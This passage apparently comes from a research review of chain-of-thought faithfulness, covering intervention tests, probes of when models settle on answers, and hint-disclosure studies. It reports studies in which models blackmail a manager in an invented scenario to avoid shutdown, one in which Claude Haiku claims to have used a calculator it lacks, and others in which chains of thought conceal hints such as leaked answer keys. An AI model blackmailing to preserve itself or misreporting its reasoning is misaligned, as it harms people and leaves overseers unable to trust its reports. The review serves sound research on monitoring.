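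The proofs are much weaker evidence against Kambhampati and colleagues, who don't predict that models will fail at hard problems. They argue that trust should come from checking the solution instead of reading the trace, and mathematicians came to accept the Riemann proof that way. Several independent programs checked the finished Lean code, and the checks didn't depend on how Claude or Alpöge had arrived at it.

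A valid proof also doesn't have to describe how it was discovered. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that the checks establish the theorem without explaining the proof, and that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. An expert guided the work repeatedly over months, so even a complete set of Claude's chains of thought would leave out part of how the proof came about.

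Most of OpenAI's October results each came from a single prompt, which would make it easier to connect one trace to one proof. But the company published few records of how its models found them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, examined OpenAI's release of papers on 372 open problems and found prompts for only ten. The same ten came with what OpenAI called reasoning traces, but these were summaries of the model's attempts. To show that a particular trace produced a proof, researchers would need the original text and would have to rerun the model with parts of it removed or changed.

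## Does the answer change when the written steps are changed?

Researchers can edit part of a chain of thought, let the model continue from the edited text, and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the answer depended on the text in some way. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, and much of the debate about these *intervention tests* is over what it means.

### Five ways to change a chain

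Many later experiments build on the tests that Lanham and colleagues ran in 2023. One problem in those tests is about an invented people, the Huhulians. Among all Huhulians, 30% own at least one television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model had to find the percentage of all Huhulians who own at least four. It wrote that 24% of 30% is 7.2% and chose that option. An experimenter could change these written steps in several ways.

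| Test | What the experimenter does | What the model does next |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting short | keeps only the first sentence or two | answers at once |
| Inserting a mistake | changes 24% to 20% and removes the rest | writes a new ending, then answers |
| Rewording | puts the opening sentences in other words | writes a new ending, then answers |
| Deleting a step | removes one sentence and keeps the others | answers at once |
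| Resampling | removes a sentence and everything after it | writes its own replacement, many times over |

When Lanham and colleagues inserted the mistake, the model calculated 6%. That was not one of the options, so it chose 4.67%.

### The 2023 results

Lanham and colleagues tested a chat assistant with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They collected 100 chains of thought per question, averaging four sentences each. They cut each chain short after its first sentence, then after its second, and so on, asking for an answer each time to find out how early the answer was settled.

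They summarised the results as the *area over the curve*. The curve shows how often the model already gives its eventual answer as it reads more of the chain. Suppose the answers for four-sentence chains match 40% of the time with no sentences, 40% with one, 50% with two, 80% with three and 100% with all four. If we join the points with straight lines, the average height of the curve is 60%, so the area over it is 0.40. An area of zero means that cutting the chain never changes the answer.

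| Questions | Area, cutting short | Area, inserting a mistake | Accuracy without and with steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28%, 43% |
| LogiQA (logic from a civil service exam) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42%, 43% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71%, 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96%, 96% |

On AQuA, writing out the full chain of thought changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time. On ARC Easy and two other sets of science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time. How often the steps changed the answer had little to do with how much they helped. On LogiQA, they changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one percentage point, so they must have lost nearly as many right answers as they gained.

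In the rewording test, a second model paraphrased the opening of each chain without seeing the question. Accuracy stayed about the same, which suggests that the benefit did not come from information hidden in the exact wording.

Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes by checking how often a model's answer with the chain differed from its answer without it. On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. In a separate test on addition, the chain changed fewer answers as the models got larger or the sums got easier. The researchers concluded that people who need faithful reasoning may have to choose a less capable model.

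### How much of this is accuracy?

Part of this pattern follows from accuracy alone. If a model gets a share p of the questions right without steps and a share q right with them, it must get at least p + q − 1 right both ways, and its answers to those questions are the same. On ARC Easy, p and q are both 96%, so at least 92% of the answers must stay the same whether or not the model uses its chain of thought. The formula sets no minimum for AQuA.

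Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison of answers with and without a chain on three families of open models. In the Llama 2 family, larger models again changed their answers less often. Some very small models' answers also seemed not to depend on the chain, but mostly because these models favoured a particular answer letter with or without one.

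To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues shuffled the answer options and measured how often the model chose the same letter again without a chain. They then divided the share of unchanged answers by that rate. Accuracy explained almost none of the variation in the scores before the correction (R² = 0.025) and most of it afterwards (R² = 0.74). The researchers warn against using the measure to judge faithfulness.

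Their correction probably creates some of that correlation. When the options change order, an accurate model picks the answer's new letter, so with four options it repeats the old letter only about a quarter of the time. Dividing by this small number raises the model's score. But the warning holds without the correction, because the minimum of p + q − 1 applies to the original measure too. A model that could have answered without steps will look unfaithful on this measure even if its chain accurately describes how it got the answer.

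### Errors on easy and hard problems

Two studies in September 2026 examined the role of difficulty again. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took problems that a model had solved, corrupted one step, removed everything after it and had the model continue from there. They chose this method to avoid asking for the answer in a separate turn, which would encourage the model to solve the problem again. The table shows how often the final answer became wrong.

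| Model | GSM8K (school word problems) | MMLU (exam questions) | BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

The three columns aren't strictly comparable, because the errors in the word problems were wrong numbers or operations, while those in the other two sets were mostly false statements, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was right. Jia and Mu therefore ran further tests on Gemma, and found that numerical errors led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time on BIG-Bench Hard's multistep arithmetic, about 16 times the rate on the school problems. The rate for false statements rose less, from 6.5% to 18.6%. In Jia and Mu's statistical model, difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the explained variation and the kind of error for under 1%. On the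 hard arithmetic, though, the kind of error clearly mattered a lot.

The best evidence for an effect of difficulty comes from 29 MMLU subjects, which share one question format and one set of errors. Gemma's rate ranged from 7.5% on high-school psychology to 53.7% on a set of global facts. The BIG-Bench Hard figure is less reliable because the scoring marked some right answers as wrong. In a random sample, human annotators put the rate at 24%, compared with 44% under the original labels. The 24% rate was still higher than the rates on the exam questions (15%) and the word problems (0%).

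A model that ignores an error in its written steps may still need the step it writes next. After reading, incorrectly, that 20% of television owners have four or more, it can go back to the question, write "24% of 30% is 7.2%", and take its answer from that line. Gemma ignored the error in 94.5% of its continuations on GSM8K, but this doesn't establish Jia and Mu's conclusion that the steps on easy problems are *decorative*.

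The small model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs passed on far fewer errors. Jia and Mu attribute this to the model's tendency to check its work. But they changed only the write-up that follows its main reasoning, so the model may have worked out the answer before it reached the error.

### Deleting one step

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested 16 models, including several commercial ones. They removed one sentence from a chain of thought, showed the model the question and the remaining sentences, and asked for the answer. In a second test, they showed it the question with only one sentence from the chain.

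| Model and task | Deletions that changed the answer | Single sentences that gave the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6-R, medical questions | 1.7% | 88.9% |
| Kimi-K2.5, school word problems | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, school word problems | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini, school word problems | 87.5% | 1.7% |
| o4-mini, positive or negative reviews | 88.3% | 1.6% |

The Claude result covers 486 questions, and the model wrote about six steps for each. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that its reasoning was decorative. In their example, the model diagnoses a patient with kidney injury after a heart procedure, and one of its steps interprets a raised count of a type of white blood cell. Deleting this step leaves the blood count in the question, and a model that gets 93.4% of such questions right can easily interpret it again.

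Basu and Chakraborty also conclude that training with reinforcement learning makes models use their steps, because o4-mini and the R1 models had high rates of change. However, the o4-mini figures look wrong. A review is either positive or negative, so even a guess should match the model's original answer about half the time. Given the review and one sentence of its own reasoning, o4-mini matched only 1.6% of the time. The most likely explanation is that many test calls returned no readable answer and the scoring counted these as changes. Basu and Chakraborty had already found a similar fault in how they extracted answers about news topics, and correcting it lowered Claude's rate of change from 73% to 3.5%.

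Kimi's results have a similar problem. It scored 96% on the word problems with steps and 2% without, yet deleting a step almost never changed its answer. Basu and Chakraborty call this *scaffolding*, meaning that a model needs to write steps but doesn't need any particular one. But Kimi also scored 0% on the reviews with three different prompts for a direct answer, when guessing would score about 50%. It probably failed to give an answer in the expected form, so the low scores don't show that it needed its steps.

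### When either of two steps is enough

Even with perfect scoring, deleting one step at a time can miss a chain that the answer depends on. Suppose a model can't multiply 47 by 86 without written steps, and it writes two calculations:

1. 47 × 80 + 47 × 6 = 3,760 + 282 = 4,042.
2. 50 × 86 − 3 × 86 = 4,300 − 258 = 4,042.

| Deleted | What the model can still read | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | both calculations | 4,042 |
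| the first calculation | 4,042, from the second | 4,042 |
| the second calculation | 4,042, from the first | 4,042 |
| both | only the question | a guess, perhaps 4,142 |

The single-deletion test gives this chain a score of zero, the same as a chain that the model ignored. Only deleting both calculations reveals the difference. Models often repeat themselves like this. In one of Basu and Chakraborty's examples, GPT-5.4 reads the review "very, very slow" and writes five steps. It gives the same answer when it is shown the review with only one of those steps, whichever one it is.

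Basu and Chakraborty reject this objection. They argue that if a chain contains k independent routes to the answer, deleting a step changes the answer at most 1/k of the time. GPT-5.4 changed its answer on reviews after 0.1% of deletions, so they infer that it would need at least 1,000 separate routes, which is absurd. But their inequality implies that k is at most 1,000, not at least 1,000, and in the multiplication example, two routes are enough to make the rate zero.

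One of their own experiments supports the objection by showing that single deletions matter more when each step contributes something different. They wrote some reviews with a single telling word and others with conflicting signals, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story. Deleting a step changed Claude's answer 3% of the time on the single-word reviews and 35% of the time on the conflicting ones.

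Testing steps in groups would help, but the number of possible groups grows quickly. A chain of 144 sentences has 10,296 possible pairs to delete.

### Letting the model write the replacement

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, replaced steps by resampling. They used a 14-billion-parameter R1 distillation and ten hard mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one chain that reached the right answer and one that didn't. The chains averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence, they had the model continue 100 times from just before it and 100 times from just after it. Of the runs that started before the sentence, they kept only those in which the new sentence meant something different from the original.

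Let P(a) be the share of the kept runs that end in answer a, and Q(a) the share of runs with the original sentence that do. The sentence's importance is

Σₐ P(a) × ln(P(a) / Q(a))

This sum, called the KL divergence, is zero when the sentence makes no difference to the answers. If 80% of runs are right with the sentence and 40% without it, and all the wrong runs give the same answer, the sentence's importance is about 0.38.

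In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20, but the leading 6 is 110 in binary, so the answer is 19. The model's reasoning at first led toward 20. In sentence 13, the model wrote a plan to convert the number to decimal and then to binary, and the share of continuations that reached 19 rose sharply. A test that forces an immediate answer would miss this effect, because at sentence 13 the model had not yet done the conversion.

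Over all 20 chains, sentences that made plans or expressed doubt had more influence than calculations when measured by resampling. When Bogdan and colleagues forced the model to answer immediately, calculations had the most effect. These results are consistent if a plan largely determines the calculations that follow. The model would then replace a removed calculation with much the same one, so resampling would give that calculation a low score even if the answer depended on it completely.

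In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) dealt with such repetition by resampling each time the deleted idea reappeared, until it no longer did. They studied four models in an invented scenario where a company's AI agent learns from emails that a manager is having an affair and will shut the agent down that afternoon. From each model, they took 20 chains that ended in blackmail.

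Sentences such as "My primary goal is survival" disappeared after about one to four rounds, and removing them had almost no effect on what the models did. This is stronger evidence than a single deletion would provide, because the idea was also absent from the rest of the chain. It suggests that these statements did not cause the blackmail, though a model could still pursue survival without writing about it.

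Removing plans had a larger effect, but partly because of the method. If researchers keep only runs in which no plan to threaten the manager ever appears, they will mostly keep runs in which the model doesn't threaten him.

Macar and colleagues also tested whether it matters who writes the new sentence. They inserted doubts and ethical concerns, such as "But is that ethical?", into the chains. Handwritten sentences and sentences taken from other chains barely changed how often the models resorted to blackmail. Similar sentences that the model itself generated at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. A handwritten edit may therefore have little effect because it doesn't fit the text around it.

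### Early and late steps

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured changes in confidence, which can reveal an effect even when the answer stays the same. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on bracket matching, logic puzzles and school word problems, using 100 examples of each. They corrupted one step, cut off the rest and measured the model's margin M, which is how strongly it favoured the right answer over the best alternative. The effect of the corruption is

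100 × (M with the clean chain − M with the corrupted chain) / |M with the clean chain|

They call the step with the largest average effect the *reasoning horizon* and place it 70% to 85% of the way through a chain. They suggest that later steps contribute so little that developers could remove them.

Their figures don't show such a regular pattern. Going by the chain lengths they list, only three of the nine combinations of model and task peak in that range. On the logic puzzles, two models peaked at the last of 16 steps. A low effect after the peak is also hard to interpret, because corrupting a late step leaves the earlier ones intact, and Ye and colleagues acknowledge that those may already have been enough to produce the answer.

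Jia and Mu also found that later errors did less damage. An error a quarter of the way through the chain led to a wrong answer 33.5% of the time, compared with 22.5% for an error three quarters of the way through. One reason is that an early error has more steps to spread through. But a late step can still matter a great deal if it contains the calculation that determines the answer. On Lanham and colleagues' algebra problems, the model seldom gave its eventual answer until it could read the last two sentences of its reasoning.

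In one case, corrupting the chain made a model more confident. Gemma got 99% of the logic puzzles right, and its margin grew by 52.5% on average when Ye and colleagues corrupted a step. They think the chain interfered with an answer the model already had. But the wording of the errors may have contributed. One error changed "Every wumpus is a zumpus" to "No wumpus is a zumpus", and the "no" could push a model toward answering "false".

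### When a changed answer overstates the case

A changed answer can also be misleading. The other September 2026 study, *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026), compared editing the text with changing the network's internal activity. Its problems were chains of two to six lookups among made-up names, such as finding the r of X and then the s of the result. Each edit replaced one intermediate name with another that led to a different, known answer. The researchers could then check whether the model switched to that answer, which is a much more specific test than checking for any change.

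Editing the text made Qwen3-4B switch to the predicted answer 88.2% of the time. The second test left the text unchanged and replaced the internal vectors at that step, in one layer, with vectors from a run in which the model had written the other name. The model then switched 76.9% of the time. The gap between the two rates was largest on the easiest problems, at about 20 points for problems with two lookups and 7 points for those with six.

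Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much a model relies on its written steps, since the model may detect the altered text and adjust to it. But their internal test may understate that reliance, because replacing vectors in one layer leaves the original name in the layers below, where it can still affect later tokens. Even when they replaced the vectors for the underlying fact in the prompt, only 83% of answers switched. In both tests, the model used most of its written steps on this task.

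In the internal test, the smaller Qwen3-1.7B's rate fell from 68% with two lookups to 30% with six, so it relied on its written steps less as the problems got harder. This does not match the pattern that Jia and Mu would lead us to expect. Harder problems can make a model need its steps more, but they can also make a weak model worse at using them.

### What an unchanged answer shows

If a model gives the same answer after one of its written steps is edited, it didn't need that step in its original form, given everything else it could read or write. This doesn't show that the model could have reached the answer without any written steps. Another step may have contained the same result, or the model may have worked it out again from the question.

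Removing the entire chain avoids the problem of redundant steps. If the model then gives the same answer immediately, it didn't need to write the steps, but it may still have used them when they were there. Editing the text can't rule this out, because it only shows how the model responds to different text. To find out whether the model used the original chain, researchers also need evidence from inside the network, such as probes that detect when it has settled on an answer.

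## When does a model settle on its answer?

Researchers look for a model's answer at many points along its chain of thought to find out when the model settles on it. If the model has settled on the answer before it writes the first step, the steps can't be how it found that answer, but they may well be if the answer forms as the model writes.

### Ways of looking for an answer

| Method | What researchers do | What it can wrongly suggest |
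|---|---|---|
| Probe | train a small classifier to predict the final answer from the network's internal activity | that the model has decided, when the answer is only one of several things it has computed |
| Forced answer | cut the chain off and make the model answer at once | that the model already had an answer, when the demand made it produce one |
| Text monitor | have a second model read the chain so far and name the answer, if the text has reached one | that the model is undecided, when it just hasn't written its answer yet |
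| Attribution graph | map which internal features drive one particular output | that the map is complete, when the method captures only part of the network |

A forced-answer test cuts a model's reasoning short and makes it answer. Lanham and colleagues used this test in 2023, and researchers now apply it to reasoning models. *Why2Speak* (2026) warns that a probe placed at the end of the reasoning may only pick up what the model has just written.

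None of these methods defines what it means to have settled. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, propose a definition for yes-or-no questions. At each point in the text, let S(yes) be the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to answering yes, and S(no) the same for no. Then

δ = S(yes) − S(no)

A model counts as committed from the first point where δ favours its eventual answer by at least 2 (about 88% to 12%), provided δ never favours the other answer between then and when the answer appears. When Qwen3-4B had to say in a fixed five-line format whether a sum was even, it committed about 17 tokens before its answer, which appeared after about 43 tokens. On another task it sometimes committed early to a wrong answer. Researchers can check that δ never switched only after the model has finished, so a strong preference halfway through a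 chain does not yet count as commitment.

### Answers readable before the first step

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested probes on the last token before the reasoning began, using five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and four kinds of yes-or-no question. It scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was at least 0.988 for spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour, but only 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction, where written steps helped the models most.

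Cox and colleagues also added the probe's "yes" or "no" direction to the network's activity while the model wrote. This flipped answers more often than random changes of the same size did. In one case the model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, to support its new answer. But because they added the direction at every token, the experiment doesn't show that the model's state before the first step had fixed the answer.

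Another of their tests suggests that the model hadn't settled on its answer. Replacing the chain with one that pointed to the opposite answer changed more than half of every model's answers on anachronisms, the task where the probes were nearly perfect. Replacing the chain with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The models mostly had an answer without the steps, but they would still abandon it if the text pointed to a different one.

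Decisions about what to do can also be readable early. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could predict whether a reasoning model would call a tool, sometimes before it wrote any reasoning tokens. Pushing the network's activity toward the other choice flipped between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the test. *Why2Speak* reports that a model's decision to act or abstain became readable only late in its reasoning. Three quarters of the way through, probes did little better than a classifier that saw only the text (an AUC of 0.64 to 0.68, against 0.63). At the end they reached 0.976.

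### Readable but not settled

A model can have the right answer available before it writes out its working and still end up with a wrong one. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied addition in Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, at several stages of its training. An early version got 99 of 100 problems right when it had to give the sum immediately, but only 90 when it wrote out its working. It could answer all ten of the problems it missed correctly without working. In those ten cases, being able to give the right sum at the start didn't mean the model had settled on it.

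Dalton also made the model answer at every step of longer sums. Accuracy started high, dropped sharply after the first few steps and recovered near the end. By the halfway point, at most 18.8% of chains had reached a correct answer that stayed correct at every later step. The dip doesn't prove that the model had lost track of the sum, because, as Dalton notes, interrupting a column-by-column calculation may make it report a partial result.

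A probe can also predict the final answer correctly by detecting the word the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, used puzzles in which the model discusses several candidates before it chooses one. They trained one probe to predict the candidate the model would name next and another to predict its final answer. Just before Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong candidate, the first probe was right 96.6% of the time and the second 22.1%, close to the guessing rate of 18.6%. The final answer became easy to read only when the model was about to write it in its conclusion, with accuracy rising from 18.2% sixteen tokens before that point to 85.7% one token before.

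The result was reversed for Qwen3-8B on MMLU's exam questions with long reasoning switched on, where the final answer was much easier to read than the next candidate. Han and colleagues changed the model, the task and the type of probe together, so they can't tell which change caused the reversal. Their warning therefore applies least clearly to probe results from reasoning models on exam questions.

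### *Reasoning Theater*

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared probes, forced answers and a text monitor on the same chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. The four-option questions came from a cleaned-up version of MMLU, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that often need several steps.

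Probes that read a single token did little better than chance, so Boppana and colleagues used *attention probes*, which combine all the tokens so far and learn how much weight to give each. The monitor was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which could reply that the text hadn't yet reached an answer.

On MMLU, the probes and forced answers matched the model's final answer with high accuracy from the start, long before the monitor could identify it. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started with much lower accuracy and improved together. Boppana and colleagues call a chain *performative* if it continues to read like step-by-step reasoning without revealing that the model is already confident.

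The gap score is the difference between the slopes of the probe's and the monitor's accuracy curves, calculated for each 5% of the chain and then averaged. A score of zero means that the two methods improved at the same rate.

| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
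| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

For R1 the gap almost disappeared on the hard questions, but for GPT-OSS about half of it remained. The measure also has limits. A probe that stayed ahead of the monitor by a constant amount would score zero. And because the monitor couldn't detect an answer until the text reached one, a chain that weighed all four options before choosing would show a gap even if the weighing was useful.

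Model size had a similar effect to difficulty. Boppana and colleagues compared R1 with four smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. On MMLU, the probe was accurate almost immediately for R1, but for the 1.5-billion-parameter model it started near chance and improved mainly in the second half of the chain. Its results were about the same for the models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. A large model may simply recall an answer that a small one has to work out, though the smaller models were also trained differently, which may explain some of the difference.

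Chains of thought often contain apparent turning points, where the model backtracks, reconsiders or has an "aha" moment. In 215 of R1's 522 MMLU chains, the probe was at least 90% confident from start to finish. These chains had 0.020 turning points per step, against 0.045 in the others. Boppana and colleagues conclude that turning points reflect genuine uncertainty, and the result is some evidence against Kambhampati and colleagues' suspicion that they only imitate human habits. But the Boppana abstract goes too far in claiming that turning points occur "almost exclusively" in chains with large shifts in belief, since the consistently confident chains still had nearly half as many per step as the others.

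The timing was also inconsistent. On MMLU, R1 reconsidered about twice as often in the ten steps after a shift in the probe's reading as at other times. This pattern did not appear on GPQA-Diamond, and in GPT-OSS the turning points tended to come before the shifts. Changing the window length or the minimum size of a shift altered these patterns substantially.

Two of R1's chains show the contrast. Asked about the term "New World Order", R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe stayed above 90% on the same answer. The other question was what `print tuple[0]` outputs in Python 3. The probe's top answer was at first the one that would be right in Python 2. At step 38, R1's text mentioned the difference between the versions, and both the answer in the text and the probe's reading changed.

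Boppana and colleagues then used the probe to stop R1 early, taking its prediction as the answer. On MMLU, stopping at 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence saved 50% of the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy. The abstract gives different savings, up to 80% on MMLU and up to 30% on GPQA-Diamond. The 50% saving suggests that chains on hard questions, though they begin with real reasoning, can also continue well past the point where the answer is available.

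### A jump in confidence

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) kept a reasoning chain only if the model got the problem wrong without written steps and the steps raised its confidence by at least 0.5. They cut each chain after every sentence and made the model answer at each cut. The *commitment boundary* is the sentence with the largest rise in confidence, pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁, where pᵢ is the model's confidence in its answer after sentence i.

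Confidence usually jumped instead of building up gradually. For gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary came after 43% to 68% of the tokens in gpt-oss-20b's chains, depending on the test, but after only 13% to 23% in Gemma 4's. Its position depended more on the model than on the task, whereas Boppana and colleagues emphasise difficulty. Both could be right if difficulty mostly determines whether a model has an answer at the start, and training determines how long it keeps writing once it has one.

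Before the boundary, the models often held a wrong answer with some confidence and later dropped it. On a set of competition mathematics problems, gpt-oss-20b's chains averaged 688 tokens when they included such a guess and 306 when they didn't. Separate chains for the same problem often contained the same wrong guesses, which suggests that the problem itself led the model to them.

Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary *epiphenomenal*, meaning it has no effect on the answer. To test this, they changed some of the numbers by up to 5 in gpt-oss-20b's chains on AIME problems.

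| Numbers changed | Answers kept, changes before the boundary | Answers kept, changes after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison is uneven because changing numbers after the boundary left all the earlier working intact, while changing numbers before it also meant removing everything that followed, so the model had no chance to catch the error. Even with the earlier working intact, changing half the later numbers altered 28% of the answers. This shows that the model still reads the later text, though that text may add little when everything goes well.

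### Agreement between the text and the network

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, measured commitment step by step in nine open models on seven sets of problems. They used the *logit lens*, which applies the network's final read-out to earlier layers to see which token each would predict. They counted a model as committed once the probability of the correct answer passed 0.3, then checked whether that answer had appeared in the text yet. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps on average.

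We shouldn't read the other 38.1% as the share of steps written after a hidden decision. A mismatch can also occur when the text mentions the answer before the model settles on it, perhaps only as a candidate. The measure also tracks only the correct answer, so a model that had settled on a wrong one would look uncommitted.

Li and colleagues classified 58% of the mismatches as *confabulated steps*, in which the internal reading hardly changed while the model kept writing. Replacing the text of these steps lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. This is better evidence than the timing alone that the models didn't need those steps.

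Agreement between the text and the network varied much more between tasks than between models. It reached 91.4% for Llama 3.1 8B on one set of logic problems and fell to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B on ProsQA, a planning task. Written steps tended to help more on tasks with lower agreement, though this trend depended heavily on ProsQA.

The probes and forced answers suggest that models often settle on an answer early when they could answer from memory, and less often when the question needs several steps. Models differ widely in this, and individual questions can be exceptions in either direction, as R1's Python answer and Olmo's lost sums show.

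### Two answers traced through a network

Probes can locate an answer but can't show where it came from. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses attribution graphs to trace an answer's origin. The method, described in the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*, substitutes a *replacement model* for parts of the network. The replacement model's features often represent recognisable concepts, such as "ends in 6". The researchers trace which features drive a given token, keep the most important ones, and suppress them in the real model to check that the output changes as expected.

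The graph for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku shows the two parallel routes in more detail. One combined "near 36" and "near 60" into "the sum is near 92". The other used the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Haiku gave its answer before writing that it had carried the 1, so the example can't show whether a chain of thought concealed an early decision.

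In one trigonometry problem, Haiku was given a suggested answer of 4. It had to find cos(23423), which it can't calculate directly, and multiply the result by 5. To check that Haiku had reached its intermediate value of 0.8 by working backwards from 4, the researchers suppressed the features for the suggested answer and for the multiplication by 5, which moved the model away from 0.8. When they changed the suggested answer, Haiku's working changed to reach the new one.

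On a similar problem with √0.64, Haiku actually took the square root of 64, and it reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested. When it had to find the cosine without a hint, it claimed to have used a calculator it didn't have, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation. All three chains could look equally competent to a reader.

These are selected successes on a small model from 2024. The method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. It also takes the network's attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why Haiku used the hint.

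### Text after the answer

A model that continues writing after it has an answer may be checking that answer. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) looked for such checks in the chains of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems, marking each place where the text reached a possible answer. Between 16.8% and 47.8% of all tokens came after the first possible answer. More than 90% of the later passages kept the same answer or replaced it with an equivalent one, and for most models fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer.

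Accuracy still rose by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points between the first answer and the last. Whether that gain is small depends on how many errors there were to correct. If a model's first answer is right 80% of the time, a gain of 2 points removes one error in ten. Checks are also useful when they confirm a right answer, but experiments that measure only whether the answer changed can't detect this. Scalena and colleagues also acknowledge that the later text might adjust the model's confidence or help it with follow-up questions.

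Cases where the first answer is wrong are a fairer test of checking. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five wrong first answers after it began to check, and each time it changed only the formatting. Kang and colleagues also found that models checked more on easy problems than on hard ones, where their first answers were more often wrong.

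## Do the written steps disclose what moved the answer?

A chain of thought can include steps the model actually used and still leave out something that pushed it toward its answer, such as a remark by the user. Probes and forced answers can show when a model settles on an answer, but they seldom show why. To test whether the text discloses an influence, researchers usually introduce one themselves.

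### The hint test

In a *hint test*, a researcher records a model's answer to a question, then repeats the question with a hint that points to a different option, usually a wrong one. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably moved the answer, and the researcher checks whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. If 200 answers switch to the hinted option and 50 of their chains of thought mention the hint, the disclosure rate is 25%.

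The calculation excludes the other 800 questions. Some of the 200 switches may have happened by chance. If 20 of them would have happened on a second attempt without any hint, the hint changed only 180 answers, and the rate is closer to 28%.

Barez and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Turpin and others in which GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option that a rearranged prompt favoured. The models' accuracy fell by up to 36%, and they never mentioned the arrangement. Barez and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Chen and others in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a planted answer about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

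### Twelve open models

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice exam questions. All the hints for a given question pointed to the same wrong option, chosen at random. Five of the hints were sentences or tags added to the prompt, and these led the models to switch answers 10,276 times.

| Hint | Switched answers | Disclosed, by a single judge | Disclosed, by keywords and a panel |
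|---|---|---|---|
| the model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| a Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| tags in the prompt contain an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| the automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| someone got this answer by unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| all five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

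The single judge was another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, which decided whether the chain relied on the hint to reach its answer rather than merely mentioning it. The other method first searched for phrases such as "the professor believes" and counted any match as disclosure, then had three models vote on the remaining chains. With the professor hint, nearly every chain passed this looser test, but the judge found that only about half presented the professor's view as a reason for the answer. A chain can pass the looser test but fail the judge's if it names the professor and argues for the same option on other grounds.

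Young suggests that models may be trained to flag rule-breaking, which would explain the high rates for the last two hints. Young also suggests that deferring to an authority may conflict with how developers train models to reason. The study doesn't test either idea. The wording could also have contributed, since the hint about unauthorised access included an instruction to use the information, which gave the model a reason to mention it.

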